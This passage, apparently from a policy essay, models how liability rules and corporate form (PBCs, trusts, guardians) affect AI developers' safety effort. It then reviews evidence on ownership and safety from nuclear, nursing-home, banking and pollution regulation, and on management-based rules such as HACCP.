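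Suppose two companies both have a θ of 0.25 and differ only in their decision-makers. Decision-makers at the indifferent company care nothing about harm they will not pay for (λ = 0), so w is 0.25 and effort is 0.2. At the concerned company, λ is 2/3, so w is 0.75 and effort is 0.6. The table shows how this 0.4 gap in effort changes as the law changes.

| Legal situation | Effort, indifferent company | Effort, concerned company | Gap |
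|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for a quarter of the harm, no rule | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same liability, enforced minimum of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Same liability, enforced minimum of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Liability for all the harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Same liability, on a task the rule does not cover | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No liability, on a task the rule does not cover | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Even a weak minimum of 0.5 more than doubles the indifferent company's effort, though it does not change the concerned company's. The sum of the indifferent company's safety spending and the expected harm drops from 0.66 to 0.525. The lowest possible total is 0.48, so the rule removes three-quarters of the avoidable loss. With a minimum of 0.7, both companies do exactly what the law requires, and an outsider could not tell from their conduct which one had caring trustees. Full liability also makes the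 two companies behave alike, because λ applies only to harm that the company does not pay for.

Shavell also showed that a negligence rule works better than strict liability on judgment-proof companies, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence. Suppose courts set the standard of care at 0.8, which costs 0.32 to meet. When θ is 0.25, the indifferent company ignores the standard, because its best alternative, making an effort of 0.2 and paying its share of the damage, costs only 0.18. At θ = 0.5 the two options cost it the same, and above that both companies meet the standard. But courts would have to know what reasonable care is, and because the technology is so new, they will probably look at what developers themselves have published.

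The argument for form depends on the tasks that no rule covers. An auditor can check whether a company ran the cyberattack tests in its framework, but will find it much harder to tell whether engineers spent a day or ten minutes on a strange log entry. The enforced minimum doesn't cover work on the log, so the gap there is still 0.4. The minimum could also lower effort on the log at both companies. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong incentives on a measurable task may draw effort away from tasks that can't be measured, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores stop teaching material that isn't on the test. A strict testing rule could have this effect if the same small team runs the tests and reads the logs.

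Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) why better drafting cannot get rid of such tasks. Nobody can write a contract that covers every event, so whoever controls the asset makes the decisions the contract doesn't cover. Their main example was the private prison. A contractor keeps the money it saves by hiring cheaper guards, and the government cannot list in advance all the ways cheaper guards make a prison worse.

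Statutes on frontier AI have gaps. If a model in training shows an ability that lawmakers did not foresee, the people who control the company decide whether to continue. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argue that weakening the profit motive has a drawback, since managers who gain little from their own ideas have less reason to look for improvements. In an AI company, those could include better safety methods.

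Ball's trade would widen the gap on uncovered tasks. If certification reduces θ to zero, the indifferent company makes no effort on anything the certifier misses, while the concerned company still makes an effort of 0.53. Ball partly addresses this by proposing that certifiers examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, so they would miss less. His shield also covers only customers' misuse, so the company would still be liable for harm it caused in other ways.

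The model so far assigns λ to people and leaves out corporate form. Form enters partly because it affects who runs the company. Zuckerberg's votes let him run Meta according to his own λ, whether that is higher or lower than the average shareholder's, while Anthropic's trustees can look for directors who share theirs.

Form also changes how much decision-makers gain by saving money. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) that a founder may choose nonprofit status as a commitment. He cannot take the profits home as cash, so he gains less by cutting quality after customers have paid, and customers trust him more. Suppose decision-makers value each dollar of the company's money at only a fraction k of a dollar in their own pockets. Effort in the model becomes 0.8[θ + (λ/k)(1 − θ)]. With k = 1/2, a modest λ of 1/3 is enough to produce the concerned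 company's effort of 0.6. But with the same k and λ = 2/3, effort rises to 1, above the ideal 0.8, so people who care about a mission and have little stake in the profits can put in too much effort.

### Whether mission-bound forms hold when they cost money

The model treats λ and k as fixed, but investors, founders and staff all have reasons to change them once safety becomes expensive. In 2019, for example, OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). SoftBank later made new funding conditional on ending the cap, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control as well. It gave up that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The resulting PBC has no profit cap, but the nonprofit kept the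 control that state officials had defended.

PBC status alone would not have achieved this. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". When shareholders sue, the Delaware statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could approve it. Fried and Reiter note that neither the statute nor the courts specify how much weight each interest should get, so a board could give profit 20% of the weight. It could also give profit nearly all of it. OpenAI's charter waives damages even for directors who fail this test, unless they had a conflict of interest.

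OpenAI's charter also contains a much stronger clause, which requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The attorneys general apparently required this. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain had complained that directors of the planned PBC would have no primary duty to put the charitable mission first, so on safety the campaign got much of what it wanted. In the model, directors following the clause would act as if λ were 1, which would produce an effort of 0.8 regardless of liability law. But the clause applies only when somebody treats a decision as a safety decision, and a launch date or a hiring budget can easily be treated as a commercial one.

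Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA builds a broader critique on such problems in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog published. Delaware designed the PBC to let ordinary businesses give up some profit, but OpenAI, a mission-driven organisation, used it to get permission to make money. The law that normally protects directors who sacrifice profit for the mission therefore protects directors who sacrifice the mission for profit. The waiver of damages covers the decisions that most need policing, and a court cannot measure directors' choices against a mission as broad as benefiting all humanity. Goldblatt thinks even a stricter PBC law would miss the greatest dangers, because neither steady commercial pressure nor an executive acting alone ever triggers a formal check.

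Goldblatt uses the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as a test. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic did resist, at great commercial risk. Goldblatt attributes Anthropic's resistance to its leader's conviction and not at all to its corporate form. One episode is weak evidence for that conclusion, and conviction and form may also work together. Fried and Reiter observe that managers of an ordinary corporation can get away with giving up profit if they do it modestly or occasionally, while a PBC lets them do it openly and on a large scale. A leader willing to lose a major customer on principle is therefore safer from shareholders in a PBC.

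Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. The usual criticism is that guardians give in to investors and to employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but worry more that guardians may do too much, since investors cannot remove them and nothing rewards them for serving the mission well. They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that guardians both hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

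When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who picked their own replacements and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales in Israel inconsistent with the mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, though its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business in early 2022 also pushed its shares down. The directors' attempt to end the sales led Unilever, that same year, to give the licensee everything he needed to continue them permanently.

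*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's and blames a parent company that nobody could restrain. Later events fit this reading well. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, and the new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court. Fried and Reiter report these events but reply that the directors first had four years to do considerable damage. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

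Their other case is OpenAI in November 2023. When a senior executive told the directors who had fired Altman that they could not let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". About 700 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom press reports described as among the most safety-minded leaders, later left and founded competitors. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, adds that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left within a year.

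The directors plainly failed, but it is less clear that they fit the pattern. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion before the crisis and was seeking investment at a $150 billion valuation by October 2024, so investors were alarmed but then did very well. Nobody can know how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had never acted, and Fried and Reiter say only that it "may well" have become less safe. The episode does show that legal control of a company gives little power if its staff can leave together, especially when they own shares and a rich partner has offered them jobs.

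*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund 2025) takes a more favorable view of guardians in general. It argues that a clear purpose can replace shareholder control because it gives managers direction and motivates employees. Foundations and trusts control many successful businesses, including Carlsberg and Hershey, and in Denmark enterprise foundations account for more than 70% of stock-market value. Fried and Reiter have a good answer to this. The Hershey trust needs the chocolate company's profits to run a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs its drug company's dividends to pay for research, so neither often has to choose between mission and money, whereas OpenAI's foundation has to choose whenever a profitable model is dangerous.

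To limit the damage guardians could do, Anthropic's designers let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust. Fried and Reiter recommend such a "kill switch" for any company with guardians. They expect that trustees will behave more reasonably because it exists, and that investors won't use it if humanity is in danger. But it also gives trustees less power to insist on an unpopular delay. Fried and Reiter wrote before the listing, however. If thezvi is right about who can now overrule the trust, the kill switch, which was meant to protect investors from the trustees, may mostly protect the founders.

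Caputo would make the safety groups below the board more independent. In 2024 OpenAI's board relied on such groups for information, but the chief executive appointed their members and could dismiss them. Under Caputo's proposal, modeled on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the board would ratify appointments, members would be protected against dismissal, and a separate fund would pay for the work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every developer to name the person who can stop a model and to say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Meta or xAI could adopt these measures without changing its charter, and a statute could require them of every developer. Caputo still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

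Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that a company can slow itself down but not its rivals. Fried and Reiter apply this to guardians, arguing that if only one or two companies have them, competitors will quickly take up the profitable work those companies abandon, and society will gain little. A binding rule would weaken this objection, because competitors could not take up work that the rule forbade. It would also reduce what investors give up for a mission. In the model, effort and expected damages cost the concerned company 0.26 and the indifferent one 0.18, so the concerned company's investors give up 0.08 for the mission. With an enforced minimum of 0.5, they give up only 0.035.

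## Evidence from other regulated industries on ownership and safety

The model predicts that companies with different owners will behave alike where a regulator enforces a strict minimum, and differently on work that the regulator cannot see. There are too few frontier developers to test this prediction on them, but economists have run similar tests in nuclear power, nursing care, banking and pollution control, where companies with different kinds of owners answer to the same regulator.

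### Why a raw gap between owners misleads

Simple comparisons between kinds of owner are unreliable because owners choose what they buy. Suppose investment firms tend to buy nursing homes in poor areas, where 10 of every 100 residents die each year, compared with 8 of every 100 elsewhere. Even if the new owners change nothing, a comparison will show two extra deaths per 100 residents in their homes. Comparisons can also hide harm. If new owners neglect their residents but admit healthier ones, the death rate may not change. Economists call this the selection problem. The measured gap between two kinds of owner is the effect of ownership plus the gap that would have existed anyway. The same problem arises in judging whether Anthropic's trust makes the company safer.

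The simplest remedy is to compare sites that are alike in size, location and everything else in the data. This fails if the owners differ in some unrecorded way. Difference-in-differences, a stronger design, follows sites before and after their owner changes and subtracts the change at similar sites that kept their owner. If sold plants go from 10 accidents a year to 6 while unsold plants go from 9 to 7, the estimated effect of the sale is two fewer accidents a year, not four. The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so the design is most convincing when an outsider, such as a court or a legislature, caused the change of owner.

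Another approach uses an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which owner a person gets but does not affect the outcome in any other way. Distance is one example, because patients tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and living a mile closer to one owned by an investment firm should not in itself make anyone sicker.

### Nuclear plants, where an unsafe owner loses money

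Starting in the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from electric utilities to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold power at the market price and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission remained the safety regulator for every reactor.

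Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, applied difference-in-differences to nuclear reactor sales and found that safety improved. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed workers to less radiation, even though they were running more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whose work she cites, found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

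Her explanation is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so an incident that closes it for months is very expensive for an owner who sells at market prices. A utility that could recover its costs from customers would lose less from the same closure.

The improvement may not be real, however. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined emergency shutdowns after correcting several problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from chance when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Even a zero effect would be reassuring to anyone who feared that profit-seeking owners would make plants less safe. But the sales changed both the owner and the pricing system, so neither study can separate their effects.

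The greatest weakness is that nobody can measure the most important risk, that of a disaster, so Hausman counts small mishaps and presumes that fewer of them mean a lower risk. She also stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, because without one a mishap would cost the owner much less. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, offers some evidence that the regulator matters. Reactors that spent 1% longer under review for an operating licence later had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events a month. This is only a correlation. Utilities that could afford a long review may also have run their reactors better, which would exaggerate the link, but regulators presumably took longest over the plants that worried them, which would understate it.

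Counts of reported events can also mislead. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers comply better with reporting guidelines but did not make them take more care over safety. A closely monitored station may therefore report more events than an equally safe one with less monitoring.

### Nursing homes, where quality is hard to inspect

Inspectors visit nursing homes occasionally and cannot easily tell whether staff turned a resident in bed on a given night. If ownership matters most where regulators have the least information, its effects should be visible in nursing homes.

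In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared for-profit with nonprofit homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives their pooled results as ratios of nonprofit to for-profit homes:

- Nonprofit homes had more or better-qualified staff (1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.14).
- They had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores that people get from lying too long in one position (0.91, interval 0.83 to 0.98).
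- Government inspectors cited them for fewer deficiencies, but the difference could be chance (0.90, interval 0.78 to 1.04).
- They used physical restraints less, which could also be chance (0.93, interval 0.82 to 1.05).

The ratio for deficiencies is about as far from 1 as the ratio for ulcers, but its margin of error is wider, so we can't conclude that ownership affected everything except what inspectors checked. In 40 of the 82 studies, all the statistically significant measures favoured nonprofit homes, and in three they all favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 were mixed or found nothing significant. All of this evidence is observational, so the nonprofits may have had better results because their residents were healthier or richer.

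Germany audits all its nursing homes under one statutory system, which makes it easier to compare for-profit homes with others. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) covers audits of 10,168 homes, 41% of them for-profit. The for-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10% less, which may explain the lower quality.

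The strongest study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024), compares private equity with other for-profit owners of nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. Their share of American skilled nursing homes grew from less than 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015 (NBER, *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, 2021). The study followed individual Medicare patients to see what happened after these firms bought homes. Because so many American homes were already for-profit, it could separate the effect of private equity from that of the profit motive in general (Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021). It could also separate the effect of private equity from that of joining a chain.

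Gupta and colleagues compared nursing homes before and after private equity purchases, using data from 2000 to 2017. This removes any lasting difference between the homes that investors bought and the rest. But homes under private equity took in patients with lower health risks, so raw death rates would have understated the effect of the purchases on mortality. To correct for this, the researchers used patients' distance from the facilities as an instrumental variable, and found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

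Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell under the new owners. This is the most relevant finding here because these homes were subject to the same standards as their competitors.

The main weakness of the estimate by Gupta and colleagues is that it covers only patients whose choice of home depended on distance. They conclude that private equity has "nuanced effects", with harm to a subset of patients. Sean Huang and John Bowblis (2019), in *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality*, also used distance, on data from for-profit homes in Ohio between 2005 and 2010, and found no loss of quality for long-stay residents. Both results could be right, because Gupta and colleagues measured the short-term mortality of Medicare patients. Many of these patients have just left hospital and need skilled nursing most, so cuts in nursing staff would probably hurt them first.

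### Banks, where the same rule had opposite effects

In the model, a minimum standard always narrows the gap between companies. But *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) found a case where tighter rules seem to have widened it.

They collected data on 296 banks, taking up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries. For each bank they recorded whether any shareholder held at least 10% of the votes in 2001 and, if so, what share of the profits the largest such shareholder was entitled to. They measured risk mainly by the z-score, which is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its ratio of equity to assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1% return on assets, equity worth 9% of assets and a standard deviation of half a percentage point in its return has a z-score of (1 + 9)/0.5 = 20. Its return would have to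 fall 20 standard deviations below normal to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank.

Laeven and Levine found that banks with a powerful owner were riskier. When the largest owner's share of the profits was 28 percentage points higher, the bank's z-score, which is lower for riskier banks, was about a third lower (0.42 lower in logarithms). The logarithmic estimate halved when they compared only banks in the same country, and it then fell just short of statistical significance at the usual level.

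The more surprising result is about capital rules, which make shareholders put more of their own money at risk. The table shows how a bank's risk differed, in standard deviations, when its country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter.

| Rule | Bank with no large owner | Bank whose largest owner has 50% of the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | 0.3 lower | 0.2 higher |
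| Tighter limits on non-lending business | No significant difference | 0.4 higher |
| Deposit insurance | No significant difference | 0.4 higher |

Laeven and Levine assume a straight-line relationship, so the two figures for capital rules imply that the effect vanishes when the owner is entitled to about 30% of the profits. Laeven and Levine suggest that strict rules make a bank less rewarding to own, and that a powerful owner makes up for this by pushing it into riskier business. Managers without a large stake have less reason to do so because their careers depend on the bank's survival. Regulators fixed the amount of capital, which they could measure, but owners could still choose how much risk to take with it.

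This is weaker evidence than the nursing home study. Bank ownership hardly changes from year to year, so Laeven and Levine had to compare different banks, and whatever made one family keep control of its bank may also have made the bank risky. They got the same result with several instrumental variables, including the ownership of other banks in the same country, but they still call their findings on ownership "initial, descriptive". An earlier draft, *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2006), concluded that capital requirements did not affect risk. The two versions may be compatible, since opposite effects in different banks can cancel out on average, but the difference between them shows how much the results depend on the method of analysis.

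Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the financial crisis. This fits the idea that bank shareholders want more risk than is good for everybody else.

The bank results are hard to apply to founder control. Laeven and Levine found that risk depended on an owner's share of the profits, and that the gap between that share and the owner's votes made no significant difference. Mark Zuckerberg has a far larger share of Meta's votes than of its equity, and Anthropic's founders together cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters whatever their share of the equity, so neither arrangement is much like a family that owns half a bank.

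### Polluters, and whether the penalty reaches the owner

Companies often put hazardous plants into subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Akey and Appel explain in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that some federal appeals courts had been stricter with parents, so the ruling changed the law only in some parts of the country. Because companies did not choose the change, it is the closest thing to an experiment in any of these industries.

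Akey and Appel (2018) found that subsidiaries released 5% to 9% more toxic emissions where the ruling had strengthened their parents' protection. The subsidiaries did not produce more or shift work between plants, but they spent less on pollution control. Sussman's (2019) commentary on the study puts the fall in production-related abatement at 15% to 17%. The increase in emissions came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. A March 2018 draft by Akey and Appel put the increase at 10% and also found that the shares of the most exposed parents rose by more than 1% on the ruling.

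The main weakness is that the emissions figures come from companies' own reports. Still, a change in who would pay for the damage altered how much the plants polluted, even though environmental regulation was in force throughout. A similar question could arise in AI because Google DeepMind and xAI also belong to larger groups, and California's SB 53 leaves that question to ordinary company law.

Public ownership can also make penalties less effective. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares government-owned and private facilities in the United States, using records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

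| Outcome | Government-owned facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | About 9% more likely |
| Being a high-priority violator of clean-air rules | About 20% more likely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health limits | 14% more |
| Missed water tests, late reports and similar lapses | 29% more |
| Receiving a fine for a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely |

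Public facilities, which are not run for profit, had worse compliance than private ones. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a fine on a city's water utility falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect, and that nobody can threaten to close a town's only water supply. Managers of public facilities also need political approval to raise money for compliance.

Konisky and Teodoro's study relies on statistical controls, so selection bias remains a worry, particularly if governments end up running the facilities that nobody else wants. When they included every type of facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private compliance was no longer significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that public and private water systems complied about equally well, although Konisky and Teodoro say those results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for differences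 in method. Konisky also warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

Evidence on stock-market listing is mixed. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) used American data on greenhouse gases from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies polluted less and were less likely to incur Environmental Protection Agency penalties than listed companies in the same industry and place. Private companies with a financial sponsor, such as a private equity firm, were no different from listed ones. The comparison also holds size and output constant, as Roddel reports in *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, but companies choose whether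 to list, and their reasons may be related to how they pollute. Federal law also capped greenhouse gas emissions at few existing plants in those years, so the gap mostly reflects conduct that the law did not restrict.

Independent private companies were cleaner than listed ones even though they usually have a few large owners, who in theory should want less spent on avoiding pollution than small shareholders do. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* points out that a shareholder with a tenth of a company pays a tenth of the cost of cleaner production but breathes the same air as everyone else. However, Shive and Forster found lower emissions at listed companies with more mutual fund ownership, which fits the theory better if those funds represent many small investors. For a founder who controls an AI company, the argument predicts less spending on safety as his financial stake grows, regardless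 of his voting power.

### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

*Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) starts from the observation that governments find many production decisions hard to observe and regulate, which lets companies impose costs on others, as drug companies did by marketing opioids aggressively. The nursing home and bank results fit this well. The pollution results show that detection is not enough, because regulators could see the water utilities' violations but could not impose a penalty that hurt. Ownership seems to lose its influence when the regulator can both detect problems and impose a penalty the owner feels, which is close to the definition of a binding rule.

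Nuclear power is the only one of these industries that clearly meets both conditions, so the pattern depends heavily on one case. Some null results also don't fit it. The Ohio nursing homes were no easier to inspect than others, and sponsor-backed companies polluted about as much as listed ones even though their emissions had no strict cap.

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, could have a rare accident too large for the company to pay for, but it lacks most of what seems to have made reactor owners careful. Federal inspectors work at every American reactor site, and the commission can order a shutdown. Among the main frontier AI laws, only the EU's lets a regulator withdraw a model. The financial incentives also differ, because a reactor owner loses revenue when an unsafe plant has to close, while a developer loses revenue when it holds back a model to make it safer. Hausman doubts that her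 result would hold at a plant facing closure, whose owner has no future profits to protect. A developer that expects to lose the race and run out of money might also see no future profits to protect.

Of these industries, banking has rules that work most like those for frontier AI. Regulators check a bank's capital but leave it to judge most of its own risks, much as the American framework laws let developers choose their own thresholds. A bank's failure can also hurt many people who never dealt with it. But outsiders can calculate a bank's z-score from its published accounts, while AI companies publish nothing comparable about their risk of causing a disaster.

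Nursing homes resemble AI laboratories in that outsiders cannot easily tell how carefully they work, but differ in that deaths are common enough to count. Pollution is the least similar case because it is continuous and companies can measure it in tonnes, although the lesson about parent companies and subsidiaries applies to any company that may cause more harm than it can pay for.

AI companies are hard to study in this way because accidents are infrequent. If one group of developers had 20% more accidents than another doing the same amount of work, a researcher would need to observe about 950 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if one group had twice as many accidents, the researcher would need about 70. There are only five or so leading developers and, with luck, there will be very few disasters, so that evidence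 will not exist for a long time. Researchers could count small incidents instead, as they do for reactors, but Bizet's result suggests that the companies that report most conscientiously might then look the most dangerous.

The table groups the studies by whether ownership still made a difference under regulation.

| Comparison | Protection against selection | Result | Could the regulator see the problem and make it costly? |
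|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership mattered** | | | |
| Private equity and other nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Good: same homes before and after, plus distance | Mortality 11% higher | Poor view of daily care |
| For-profit and nonprofit nursing homes (Comondore and colleagues; Geraedts and colleagues) | Weak: controls at most | Nonprofits better on staffing, ulcers and most German audit categories | Partial view, through inspections |
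| Banks with and without a large owner (Laeven and Levine) | Moderate: many controls and imperfect instruments | Stricter capital rules went with less risk in one group and more in the other | Good view of capital, poor view of risk |
| Subsidiaries with more and less protected parents (Akey and Appel) | Good: a court made the change | Toxic emissions 5% to 9% higher | Emissions reported, but the parent escaped the bill |
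| Public and private facilities (Konisky and Teodoro) | Weak: controls only | Public facilities broke rules more often | Good view, but penalties had little force |
| Independent private and listed companies (Shive and Forster) | Weak: controls only | Independent companies polluted less | Good view, but few limits to enforce |
| **Little or no harm from ownership** | | | |
| Market-priced and regulated nuclear plants (Hausman; Lei and Tsai) | Fairly good: before and after the sales | Safety no worse, perhaps better | Yes, and a shutdown was very expensive |
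| Sponsor-backed and listed companies (Shive and Forster) | Weak: controls only | No difference in pollution | Good view, but few limits to enforce |
| Private equity and other for-profit homes in Ohio (Huang and Bowblis) | Fairly good: distance | No loss of quality for long-stay residents | Poor view of daily care |

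## Evidence on rules that require companies to manage their own risks

The American framework laws require a developer to write its own risk plan and follow it. Food, chemical and mining companies have worked under similar rules for decades, so researchers have been able to see what companies do when the law requires them to be careful but lets them decide how careful to be.

### Why a regulator leaves the plan to the company

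A regulator can tell a factory which filter to fit on its chimney, or it can limit how much soot leaves the chimney and let the factory decide how to comply. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, study a third option, in which the regulator requires the factory to identify its own hazards, choose ways to control them and check that the controls work.

"Management-Based Regulation: Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals" (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that prescribing equipment suits industries where companies are alike and their technology is stable, because one solution then fits everyone. Limiting results suits harms that the regulator can easily measure. If companies vary or keep changing, and the harm is hard to measure, the regulator may do best to rely on what the companies know. Frontier AI fits this description. Disasters are too rare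 to serve as a measure of safety, and although the leading developers build similar models today, their methods change so quickly that a prescribed safeguard could soon be out of date.

The weakness of this approach is that a company that understands its hazards better than the inspector does can hide them. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the incentives with an example. Suppose studying a production process has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the company $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so a company will do it without any law if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a danger to outsiders, which the law would force the company to fix for $2 million. The study is now worth minus $100,000 on average, so the company would prefer not to do it.

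A law that only makes companies carry out their plans can therefore lead them to plan less. To prevent this, the regulator must also punish poor planning. If the study costs $50,000, the expected penalty for skipping it has to exceed $150,000, so if inspectors catch only one skipped study in ten, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million.

AI developers study their risks by testing for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks but lets them decide how thoroughly to test. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies without a reason of their own to reduce harm may "simply go through the motions".

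### Food-safety plans

American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses, touch them and smell them, which does not detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, each plant has to:

1. draw a flow chart of its production and list what could go wrong at each stage;
2. pick the "critical control points", where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level;
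3. set a limit for each point, and decide how and how often staff will check it;
4. decide what staff will do if a check fails, including how they will keep the affected food off the market;
5. keep records that inspectors can read.

A plant that cooks beef patties might make the oven a critical control point, set a minimum temperature and take readings every hour. If a batch comes out too cool, the plant holds it back, finds out what went wrong with the oven and records both steps. Safety frameworks for AI have nearly the same parts, with capability thresholds in place of temperature limits and model evaluations in place of temperature readings.

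The early results were mixed. Coglianese and Lazer report that salmonella became between 10% and 60% less common in the Department of Agriculture's meat samples, depending on the product. Infections from the seven bacteria that the CDC tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 had not finished their hazard analysis, the step that the example predicts companies will skimp on.

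Meat may have become safer anyway because even a poor plan is better than none. But the department's 1996 rules also set limits on salmonella and E. coli and backed them with laboratory tests, so the limits may explain as much of the improvement as the plans do. Coglianese and Lazer add that these before-and-after figures don't account for other causes. The same problem affects their evidence on chemical plants, where damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. The first federal rule requiring chemical companies to plan against accidents dates from 1992, so some of the fall probably came before it.

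Checking the plans was hard even with plenty of inspectors. The department had staff at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited each fish processor about once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rule.

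State officials will probably have similar trouble with AI. They can compare a developer's conduct with its framework, but only a specialist can judge whether the framework's test of a model's ability to help build biological weapons would catch a dangerous model.

### What planning laws achieved

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts did not require them to carry out the plans. Its legislators hoped that factories would find changes that both saved money and reduced pollution. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found.

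*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing states that required plants to plan how to cut pollution with states that did not. Toxic releases fell more at plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds, or about 27 tonnes, compared with similar plants elsewhere. This is the best evidence that a law can improve companies' conduct just by requiring them to plan.

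However, the gain seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. A likely reason is that factories made the cheap improvements first, and the laws did not require them to make expensive ones. Coglianese and Nash summarise a discussion in which many of the scholars and officials also believed that the largest environmental gains need major investment, which a planning rule alone would not bring about.

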